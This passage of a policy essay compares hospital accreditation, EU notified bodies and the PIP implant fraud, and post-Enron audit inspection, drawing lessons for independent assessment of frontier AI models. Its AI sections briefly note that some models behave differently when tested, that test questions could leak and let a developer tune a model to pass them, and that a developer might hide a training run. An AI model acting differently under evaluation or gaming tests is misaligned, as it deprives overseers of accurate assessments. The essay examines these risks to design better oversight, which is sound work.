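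Commenters told CMS that, under this arrangement, an accreditor might overlook faults at a hospital that had bought its advice, to make the advice look effective, or exaggerate faults to sell more advice. CMS also noted that an accreditor's board members are often senior managers of hospitals it inspects.

When CMS asked for evidence in 2018, it received 128 replies, split about evenly between defenders and critics. Most defenders were accreditors or hospitals that use their advice. They argued that internal firewalls keep consultants apart from surveyors, that the income is modest, and that nobody understands the requirements better than the people who enforce them. The last argument is the strongest, since advice that prevents an infection is useful whoever sells it. But hospitals can buy advice from independent consultants or from an accreditor that doesn't inspect them. CMS's summary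 of the replies doesn't mention any comparison of survey results between consulting clients and other hospitals, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Hospitals that kept their accreditation

Public pressure for reform grew in September 2017, when Stephanie Armour reported in the Wall Street Journal that about 350 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014. More than a third of them committed further violations that year or in the next two. The Joint Commission had revoked the accreditation of fewer than 1 percent of the hospitals that were out of compliance.

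The Joint Commission has long described its purpose as helping hospitals improve, which is a reasonable defense of a low revocation rate. A hospital that fixes a dangerous ward protects patients better than one that loses its accreditation and keeps the ward as it was. The repeated violations are harder to defend, because they suggest that many of the fixes didn't last. CMS also found hospitals that had kept their accreditation after Medicare removed them from the program. A patient who saw the accreditor's seal would have had no reason to suspect the removal. Federal law generally forbids CMS to publish accreditors' survey reports, with exceptions such as those related to its own enforcement actions.

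### New rules and fewer standards

CMS opened an investigation after Armour's article, proposed new rules in February 2024 and finalized them in June 2026. The rules take effect on 16 June 2027, almost ten years after the article. GAO (2026) reports that CMS estimates they will cost $2.6 million a year, which, if accurate, is too little to explain the delay.

The final rule forbids advance notice of surveys. Surveyors must take the same CMS training as state inspectors and can't take part in surveys of hospitals where they work or have a financial interest. An accreditor that performs poorly must publish a plan to correct its failings, and it must withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare has expelled. CMS (2026) compromised on consulting by barring accreditors from conducting mock surveys for a client before its first survey or in the 12 months before a repeat survey. An accreditor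 can still coach a hospital it will later survey for roughly two years of each three-year cycle.

Some opponents argued that Congress had never authorized CMS to regulate accreditors' business practices. CMS replied that the Medicare statute gives it broad oversight powers. Others pointed out that state agencies are inconsistent too and asked CMS to fix those first. That complaint is fair, because state inspectors had been the standard for judging accreditors.

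Meanwhile, the Joint Commission dropped more than 700 hospital requirements, effective January 2026, under its Accreditation 360 program. It gathered its main priorities beyond Medicare's rules into 14 national performance goals. It argued that these changes would relieve hospitals of unnecessary work and focus surveys on results. Surveyors with fewer requirements to check may well have more time to observe care. But one reason to delegate inspection to a private body is that its experts can require more than the government does, and the Joint Commission now requires less than it did before. The CMS rule pushes accreditors in the same direction by making them adopt Medicare's wording as their minimum, although they may still add to it.

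### Re-inspecting AI models

Validation surveys are the best part of this system to copy for AI. After a private assessor approved a model, government testers could repeat a sample of the work without seeing the assessor's results, then count the serious problems the assessor had missed. CAISI could supply some of the testers. Thomas worried about duplicating private auditors' work, and repeating only a sample would limit that duplication.

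Re-inspection could work better for AI than for hospitals, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of the model that the assessor tested, while a hospital changes between visits. But there are few developers, and a disparity rate based on five or six models a year would mean little. The agency would learn more by repeating randomly chosen parts of every assessment. It could then publish each serious problem that the assessor missed.

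Paper compliance would be a poor guide to an AI developer's safety. The FRONTIER Act's annual auditors could easily end up just confirming that the right documents exist. Patient tracing suggests a better method. An auditor could follow one model from training to release, asking engineers at each stage what they tested, what worried them and who had the power to stop the work. As in a hospital survey, the auditor would see only how people work when an auditor is present. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested.

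The hospital system's ultimate penalty would work poorly for frontier AI. Ending Medicare payments can close a hospital and leave a town without an emergency department, so CMS has good reason to hesitate. Withdrawing approval from the Joint Commission would be as awkward for CMS as revoking FINRA's registration would be for the SEC. A government that relied on an AI model would be similarly slow to shut it down. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines and 45-day restrictions are more credible threats because an official could impose them without first finding a replacement for the model.

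## How do EU notified bodies work, and when do they fail?

EU law requires companies that sell breast implants or artificial hips in the European Union to hire a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products. American hospitals, by contrast, can choose a government inspector over a private accreditor. One approval from a notified body lets a company sell the product throughout the EU. In the system's worst known failure, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland kept approving breast implants that their French maker was filling with industrial silicone.

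### How a certifier gets its authority

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set "essential requirements" (for example, a device must not endanger patients) and left the technical details to European standards organizations. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has recognized, regulators presume that its product meets the law. A manufacturer can use another method, but then it has to prove that the product complies. Either way, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product and can sell it in every member state.

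Manufacturers of most products check compliance with EU requirements themselves. For riskier products, they need a certificate from a notified body. Under the medical devices directive of 1993, a manufacturer could apply to any body designated for its type of device. The body audited the company's quality system, meaning its written procedures for design, purchasing, production and inspection. It also examined the designs of the riskiest devices and returned periodically to check that the company still followed its procedures.

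Each national government picks its own notified bodies. A national authority checks an applicant's expertise, independence and insurance, usually with help from the country's accreditation body, which assesses laboratories and certifiers. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the name. In most sectors they have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not. The Commission lists the body and its permitted tasks in a public database, NANDO.

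The national authority must keep monitoring the notified body and can suspend or withdraw its designation. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate and tell the government to act. But a certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so a patient in Portugal may depend on how carefully an authority in Slovakia does its job.

### What TÜV Rheinland saw at PIP

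Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. According to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), TÜV first approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone implants, which it did on 25 February 2004. TÜV certified the design 19 days later.

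The approved design specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. But PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002, so TÜV certified a design the company was already ignoring.

The deception was easier because PIP knew when the auditors were coming. TÜV announced all eight of the visits it made between 1998 and 2008, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). PIP employees later told investigators that they had hidden the containers of industrial silicone before audits. The directive allowed TÜV to arrive unannounced and order tests, but TÜV never had the implants inspected.

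It was harder for PIP to hide how little gel it was buying from NuSil. Its purchases dropped sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. Anyone who compared its purchases with its production would have had good reason to ask what was in the implants.

French health inspectors finally found the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. In 2016 a court found PIP's managers guilty of aggravated deception and fraud. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants risked rupturing early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. About 30,000 women in France had received the implants, and more than 18,000 had had them removed by 2018, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

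Hardly any money was left to compensate the victims. PIP's insurance policy had a limit of €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The victims therefore looked for someone who could pay, and many sued TÜV.

### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract with PIP was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required.

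In February 2017 the judges ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They gave the bodies some discretion because the directive required them to be expert and independent. But a body that came across evidence of a substandard device had to do everything necessary to check whether the certificate should stand. Otherwise, they reasoned, its duty to withdraw undeserved certificates would be "a dead letter".

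Schmitt also needed a right to compensation. In *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2017), the French text of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but did not think this gave patients a right under EU law to sue a careless one. The directive did not mention compensation, and its requirement that notified bodies carry liability insurance was not enough to imply such a right. The court left compensation to each country's law, as long as claims based on EU rules were no harder to win than similar domestic ones and were not impossible in practice. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

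Under the judgment, a notified body must investigate suspicious evidence but has only a limited duty to look for it. A body that examines fewer records may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that examines more and overlooks something.

### Ten years in the French courts

French courts repeatedly reversed earlier rulings on whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. TÜV had to pay about 1,700 victims €3,400 each while experts assessed their injuries. It had paid €5.8 million by the time an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to the Cour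 d'appel de Paris (2021).

In a separate case, Toulon judges ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 claimants, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. By mid-2021, appeals courts in Aix and Paris had found TÜV at least partly liable, while the Versailles court had ruled in its favor.

TÜV had a serious defense. It argued that PIP bought many materials for many products, so matching the gel to the implants would have required complicated accounting that auditors do only when they suspect something. It also said an official report put the rupture rate of PIP's implants between 2002 and 2007 at about 0.04 percent, no worse than other manufacturers'.

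The Cour de cassation rejected the argument about PIP's purchases on 25 May 2023. TÜV's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department between 2004 and 2009, and some had told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The judges called the gap between the gel PIP bought and the implants it made an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. The German case had rested on the finding that TÜV never inspected business records. This factual difference probably explains much of why the two countries reached opposite results.

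In another ruling that day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the judges criticized auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary, who had repeatedly noted serious problems with sterilization and complaint handling but played them down and recommended keeping the certification. The auditors had also grown steadily closer to PIP. The judges allowed claims from women outside the EU, who had trusted the CE mark too, and compensation for the anxiety of living with the implants.

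The 2023 rulings settled that TÜV was liable but not from what date. The Aix court had held it liable from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had held it liable only from September 2006, even though the lack of gel purchases in 2004 should have prompted an earlier visit. The Cour de cassation overturned both findings, so 13 years after the fraud came to light, the lower courts still had to decide which women TÜV must compensate.

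### A hip implant that did not exist

PIP lied to its certifier, but in 2012 the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, tested what certifiers would do with a dangerous product whose maker described it honestly. Their undercover reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company that wanted to sell an artificial hip, the "Changi TMH". The hip was fictitious, and its design came from a metal-on-metal model that had been recalled worldwide over safety concerns.

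The reporters presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The EU had 78 such bodies for medical devices at the time. Their dossier on the hip disclosed that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*.

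Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic nevertheless gave the hip provisional approval. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes a representative telling reporters that his organization was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The organization's fee also depended on whether the hip passed. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, recounts a meeting about a European license held in a Seoul office block, far from any European authority that might have been supervising the certifier.

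Two of the certifiers disputed the story. ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS said its technical review would have caught the problems and denied the hip a CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. SGS may be right, since provisional approval is not a certificate and the reporters never put the hip through a full assessment. They also didn't choose the 14 bodies at random, so the test can't show how common such leniency was. But a full review would have left the fee arrangement in place, and that arrangement gave the certifier a direct financial interest in the result.

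### Stricter rules and fewer certifiers

The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. Under the MDR, a national authority must now vet a prospective notified body with a joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states. The team reviews the application and visits the applicant alongside the national authority. This makes it harder for one lax government to admit a weak certifier to the whole market.

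Notified bodies must also conduct an unannounced audit of each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, on top of annual audits, and test samples of its products. They need more in-house clinical and technical expertise. A lead auditor normally can't audit the same company for more than three years in a row, which should prevent the kind of closeness that developed at PIP. Manufacturers must disclose earlier applications to other notified bodies, which makes it harder to quietly try another one after a refusal.

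These rules slowed certification and reduced the number of notified bodies. Existing bodies had to qualify again, and by 2025 only about 50 had done so for medical devices. Brexit also contributed to the drop by ending the role of several British bodies. Meanwhile, the MDR required new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* describes backlogs, slower innovation and a growing risk that hospitals would run short of devices.

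The EU extended the May 2024 deadline for manufacturers to replace their old certificates. Many now have until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, if they meet certain conditions. As a result, more than 16 years after the PIP scandal broke, patients still receive some devices that no certifier has approved under the stricter rules. The Commission also proposed to free up experts by fully reassessing each notified body after five years instead of three, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*.

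### The next reform

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a broader revision. Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Much Anticipated MDR And IVDR Revision* reports that certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, though notified bodies would still review devices periodically. Routine surveillance audits would happen only every two years, and auditors could regularly conduct them remotely, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. The proposal also includes money for closer supervision of the notified bodies, according to a European Parliament summary.

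For catching fraud like PIP's, less frequent audits are a greater worry than remote ones. PIP bought no approved gel for a whole year, and under a two-year cycle an auditor might not arrive until long after such a gap began. A remote auditor can't search a warehouse, but the best evidence against PIP was in its purchasing records, which an auditor could have read from anywhere.

In April 2026, the notified bodies themselves warned that the proposals would increase the risk to public health (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). They have an interest in selling more audits, but they also know how much can go unnoticed when audits are far apart. In August, a trade group asked for notified bodies to be given access to Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, so that they could concentrate on the riskiest devices (RAPS, *Euro Roundup*).

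The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants notified bodies to rely more on earlier assessments, including those from other member states, and manufacturers to be able to make certain updates to a device without repeating the whole assessment. The full Parliament expected to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could start negotiating with the member states' governments.

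### A small role under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows its structure from product law, including essential requirements, standards, CE marks and notified bodies, but it rarely requires an outside assessment. It lists eight areas in which AI can count as high-risk. In seven of them, including hiring and education, developers assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied recognized standards. Otherwise it has to hire a notified body, or go to a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system.

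Lawmakers justified this limit as suitable for an initial phase because certifiers had little experience with AI outside product safety. After the MDR's shortages, it was reasonable not to require thousands of assessments from firms that couldn't yet do them. The drawback is that if a company's software wrongly rejects job applicants, usually only that company has checked it before sale.

When a product already needs a notified body, as many medical devices do, that body checks any AI inside it against the AI Act's requirements as part of the product's usual assessment. Even this role may shrink, because the Commission's medical device proposal would take such devices out of the Act's high-risk category, according to Medical Device Network. The Parliament's health committee also wants to remove duplicate requirements.

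The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI but not those for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale? | When do the duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The developer if it fully applies recognized standards; otherwise a notified body or public authority | 2 December 2027 |
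| The other seven high-risk areas | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment | A notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose models, because they certify that a product is safe for its intended purpose and these models have no single purpose. EU lawmakers put the Commission's AI Office in charge of the models instead, partly to keep scarce expertise in one place rather than spread it across 27 national authorities.

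The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore supervises the most capable AI models directly, although it relies on private certifiers for hip implants.

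### Auditing frontier developers

The PIP case suggests an inexpensive check for an AI assessor, which could compare the computing power a developer bought with the training runs and services it reported. A large unexplained difference would be a reason to ask questions, since it might mean that the company had trained a model it hadn't disclosed. It would be less conclusive than 20,000 implants without any approved gel, because AI companies use the same chips for training, research and customers.

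An AI law should require such checks, not just allow them. The FRONTIER Act would let assessors see a developer's records, but TÜV could have demanded PIP's records too. Congress could list the records an assessor must compare every year and require some surprise inspections. Courts could then decide more easily whether an assessor had been careless, and the assessor couldn't protect itself by checking less.

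The MDR's joint assessments could also work for AI. Experts from another government's AI testing institute could help the American supervisor decide whether an assessor is competent. Rotating lead auditors would be harder, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and there might be only two or three assessors to employ them.

Delays like the MDR's would do more damage in AI. The EU could leave old devices on the market while certifiers worked through their queues because doctors had years of experience with most of those devices, but a new AI model has no such history. If a law required outside approval before enough assessors existed, the government would have to choose between holding back new models and allowing the release of models that had not been independently tested. It would be safer to license and fund the assessors first, then set the deadline according to how many models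 they can assess.

Europe's experience also shows a risk in Google's proposal that countries recognize one another's approvals of AI models. Recognition would spare developers repeated tests, but every participating country would depend on the least careful government in the arrangement. Each would need the right to inspect the other countries' assessors and to stop accepting approvals from any that failed.

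## Why did auditors lose self-regulation after Enron?

American law requires publicly traded companies to hire and pay an accounting firm to audit their accounts, much as EU law requires implant makers to hire a notified body. Until 2002, the accounting profession ran the system for checking auditors. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest firms, received a clean report under that system at the end of 2001, weeks after its client Enron had admitted that four years of accounts were wrong. Congress then gave the job of checking auditors to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members are appointed by the SEC and which is funded mainly by listed companies.

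### Accountants reviewing accountants

The old system began in 1977, after congressional hearings raised the prospect of federal regulation and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, offered to regulate its members instead. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The institute wrote the auditing standards and ran a section for firms that audited public companies. The section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

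Every three years, another accounting firm examined each member firm's quality controls, such as training, staff supervision and conflict-of-interest rules. The reviewed firm chose and paid the reviewer. The five-member Public Oversight Board oversaw these peer reviews on the public's behalf. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Board as their main client, but the accountants' committee in charge of peer review refused.

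Firms were rarely punished. The committee considered 368 reviews for the 2000–2001 season, and every firm it told to correct something agreed to do so. The Oversight Board's final report lists only one sanction, the expulsion of a firm that had failed an earlier review and then not made the changes it promised.

### The profession withholds the money

The Oversight Board could set its own budget, but the firms it oversaw funded it through their dues. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked it to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules, which, for example, forbid auditors to own shares in their clients. The Board agreed. Two weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations of varying seriousness.

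In May 2000 the accountants' section refused to pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary and the Board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years". The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed on narrower reviews. The Board, which had no legal power to demand documents, asked the firms for them in July 2001 and was still waiting six months later.

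The SEC could have pressed harder. It had had access to the peer review files since 1982, and its staff looked at files on 90 firms for the 2000–2001 season. SEC staff had drafted a report on what they considered major mistakes in the reviews of the five largest firms. According to a Wall Street Journal article summarized by CNN/Money (2002), the agency abandoned the draft after Harvey Pitt, a lawyer who had represented those firms, became its chairman in August 2001.

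### Andersen passes its review

Enron, a Texas energy trader, had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussing whether to keep Enron as a client noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal experts on accounting rules, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. The fees alone don't prove that Andersen went easy on Enron, since nearly half of the 2000 total was for the audit itself, but Bass's removal is much harder to explain innocently.

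Deloitte & Touche was finishing its peer review of Andersen when Enron announced in November 2001 that it would restate its accounts. Deloitte extended its review to other audits by the Houston office that audited Enron, and to Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions Enron had misreported. But it didn't look at the Enron audits themselves, because peer reviewers normally left out any audit involved in a lawsuit, and Enron's investors had already sued. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, with a letter suggesting improvements.

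The Oversight Board's staff had spent about 700 hours watching this review and agreed with the result, but the rules kept everyone from examining the most suspicious audit. There had been other warnings about Andersen, including a $7 million penalty it paid to the SEC in June 2001 over its audits of the garbage company Waste Management.

The other large firms also passed. KPMG gave Ernst & Young (EY) a clean report in the same season, and PwC had received one the year before. Reviewers could be critical, since EY found fault with McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller firm. PwC's 8,000 violations make it hard to believe that the large firms simply had better controls, though it's possible.

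On 17 January 2002, Pitt announced a plan for a new private regulator. The SEC and the profession had left the Public Oversight Board out of their talks, though it had asked to join. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at Andersen until 1981 and later led the inquiry into FINRA's failure over Madoff and Stanford. Bowsher (2002) told Pitt that the Board had voted unanimously to dissolve. The Board later compared its decision to an auditor resigning from a client it can no longer audit properly. The Board closed on 1 May.

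A jury convicted Andersen in June of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress might have settled for Pitt's plan if WorldCom, another Andersen client, had not admitted to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud in June 2002. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later. Any firm that audits an American-listed company must now register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards, inspects the firms and punishes violations. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) reports more than 1,600 registered firms worldwide.

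The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, but it isn't an SRO, because the industry doesn't run it. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, only two of whom may be certified accountants. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the SEC has also been able to remove them at will. The PCAOB's standards and budget need SEC approval, and the SEC can overturn its penalties.

Congress took particular care to make funding independent of the profession. The Oversight Board had urged this in its parting advice, citing what happened in May 2000. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore imposed a compulsory levy on listed companies, with larger companies paying more, and Congress later extended it to brokers. For 2026, the levy is $280.3 million from companies and $25.7 million from brokers (SEC, 2026).

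The act also barred auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running the client's internal audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it. That committee now hires the auditor, so executives can no longer easily dismiss one who asks awkward questions. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to a colleague after five years. The Oversight Board had wanted companies to change audit firms every seven years, but Congress did not require it.

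These rules reduce auditors' conflict of interest but don't remove it, because Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Congress relied on inspectors to watch for the effects of that conflict.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies are inspected every year, and the rest at least every three years. The inspectors choose which audits to review, and the firm can't limit or influence their choice. *15 USC 7214* also lets them examine audits that are the subject of a lawsuit, which closes the gap that kept Deloitte from reviewing the Enron audits.

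According to the PCAOB's published procedures, its inspectors look at selected parts of an audit, usually the most complex or risky, such as how the company recorded its revenue. They read the working papers and interview the auditors. If they suspect a fault, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they send a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the fault in the public report.

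Part I.A of the report covers the most serious faults, in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The report identifies each client by a letter and usually its industry instead of naming it. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of the firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't addressed them by then. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released such criticisms from two earlier reports.

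The secrecy gives audit firms a strong reason to fix their weaknesses, but a company choosing an auditor may not know about a serious one. Investors also can't tell which companies had the deficient audits.

### What a deficiency rate measures

The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits that end up in Part I.A. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

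| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

A third of BDO's inspected audits failed in 2025, but an audit can fail for lack of evidence even when the client's accounts are right. Inspectors put 18 of EY's audits in Part I.A in 2024, and only one of those clients restated its accounts as a result.

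The rates also overstate how often ordinary audits fail, because inspectors look for risky ones. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers three years of inspections. Inspectors chose 139 EY audits for their risk and found faults serious enough for Part I.A in 39 of them, or 28 percent. They chose another 48 at random or to study a special topic, and found such faults in only 4, or 8 percent. But inspectors read only part of each audit, so they must also miss some faults. The rates are useful for warning a firm about its hardest work, but they are a poor estimate of audit quality in general.

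The rate also doesn't reliably show change over time, because inspectors review a different mix of audits each year. EY's rate rose from 21 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2022, according to its own audit quality report (EY (2025)).

The latest fall, from 20 percent to 8 percent in a year for the four largest firms together, has raised suspicions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 14 or 17 percent, depending on the starting year, and suggests that the PCAOB's new leadership or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report and can then ask the SEC to review the final one. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the new ones were dated over a span of nine weeks, with EY's last. Outsiders can't check whether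 findings were removed, because the law keeps these disputes secret.

There is good evidence that most of the fall came before the new leadership took office in February 2026. In September 2025 the PCAOB's acting chairman said that early results showed fewer serious flaws, and a week later EY predicted a rate below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). EY attributes the improvement to $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. Inspectors may still have been gentler, since the SEC had already replaced the PCAOB's chair by then, but the early results make a late rewrite of the reports less likely to be the main cause.

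### Do inspections make audits better?

*The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) provides better evidence than the deficiency rates. More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies when the PCAOB began its work, and the study found that they had worse records than the firms that stayed. The auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. Some of the benefit of PCAOB oversight therefore came from weaker firms leaving the market to avoid inspection.

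*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), by the same researchers, studied the firms that remained. Auditors of larger companies must judge the client's internal controls, the checks that stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts. After inspectors found deficiencies in a larger share of a firm's internal control audits, the firm's fees rose and it gave more clients a failing opinion on their controls. It gave these opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors, which suggests that it had become more accurate and not just more cautious.

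Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries whose governments refused them. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weak controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that allowed inspections may have tightened other rules at the same time, but those reforms are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

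In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data to track how firms responded to inspections of individual audits. A serious finding led the firm to put more effort into that audit and into others the inspectors hadn't seen, but a clean result sometimes led it to put in less. Auditors apparently learned how much work would satisfy an inspector and adjusted their effort toward that level.

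None of these studies directly measures how many frauds were prevented, which would be almost impossible. Together they still provide stronger evidence than there is for hospital accreditation, because they compare auditors who face inspection or criticism with auditors who don't.

### The stolen inspection lists

Secret selection matters because a firm that knows which audits inspectors will read can improve just those. KPMG, which had done badly in inspections, did this after hiring Brian Sweet from the PCAOB in 2015. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later continued the leaks.

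The 2016 list reached KPMG after it had signed the audits but while it still had time to complete the paperwork. Senior partners had the audits chosen for inspection reviewed again, so that the teams could repair their working papers before inspectors asked for them. Early in 2017, a partner who learned that another list had arrived reported the leak, and KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed those involved. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for auditors' sharing of answers to internal training exams.

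Audits that weren't on the lists got no extra attention, so investors would have learned little about KPMG's other work from better inspection results. Similarly, an AI developer that learned an assessor's test questions could tune a model to pass them. Hidden tests are meant to prevent this, but KPMG's scheme shows how secrets can leak through hiring. The inspectors had skills KPMG needed, and KPMG could offer them better careers. An AI assessor or its overseer would recruit from an even smaller group of experts, who could usually earn more at the laboratories.

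### The PCAOB since 2025

The PCAOB no longer depends on auditors for money, but it depends on the SEC for almost everything else. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision.

The SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, then asked PCAOB chair Erica Williams to leave, and she did so in July 2025. During her three and a half years as chair, the PCAOB had imposed $83 million in penalties on auditors, 76 percent of the total in its history, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Penalties in 2025 were half those of 2024, and nearly three-quarters of the 2025 cases ended in the first half of the year.

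In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named four new board members and kept only one from the old board. The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY. A body that needs people who understand auditing can't easily avoid such ties, but they make secret disputes over EY's inspection findings look worse.

The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, after growth of about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025. It cut the chairman's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, from the $672,676 and $546,891 reported in CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Atkins called the cuts fiscal discipline. The new pay of more than $300,000 is still generous by government standards. In August the PCAOB announced that it would close the office that represented investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

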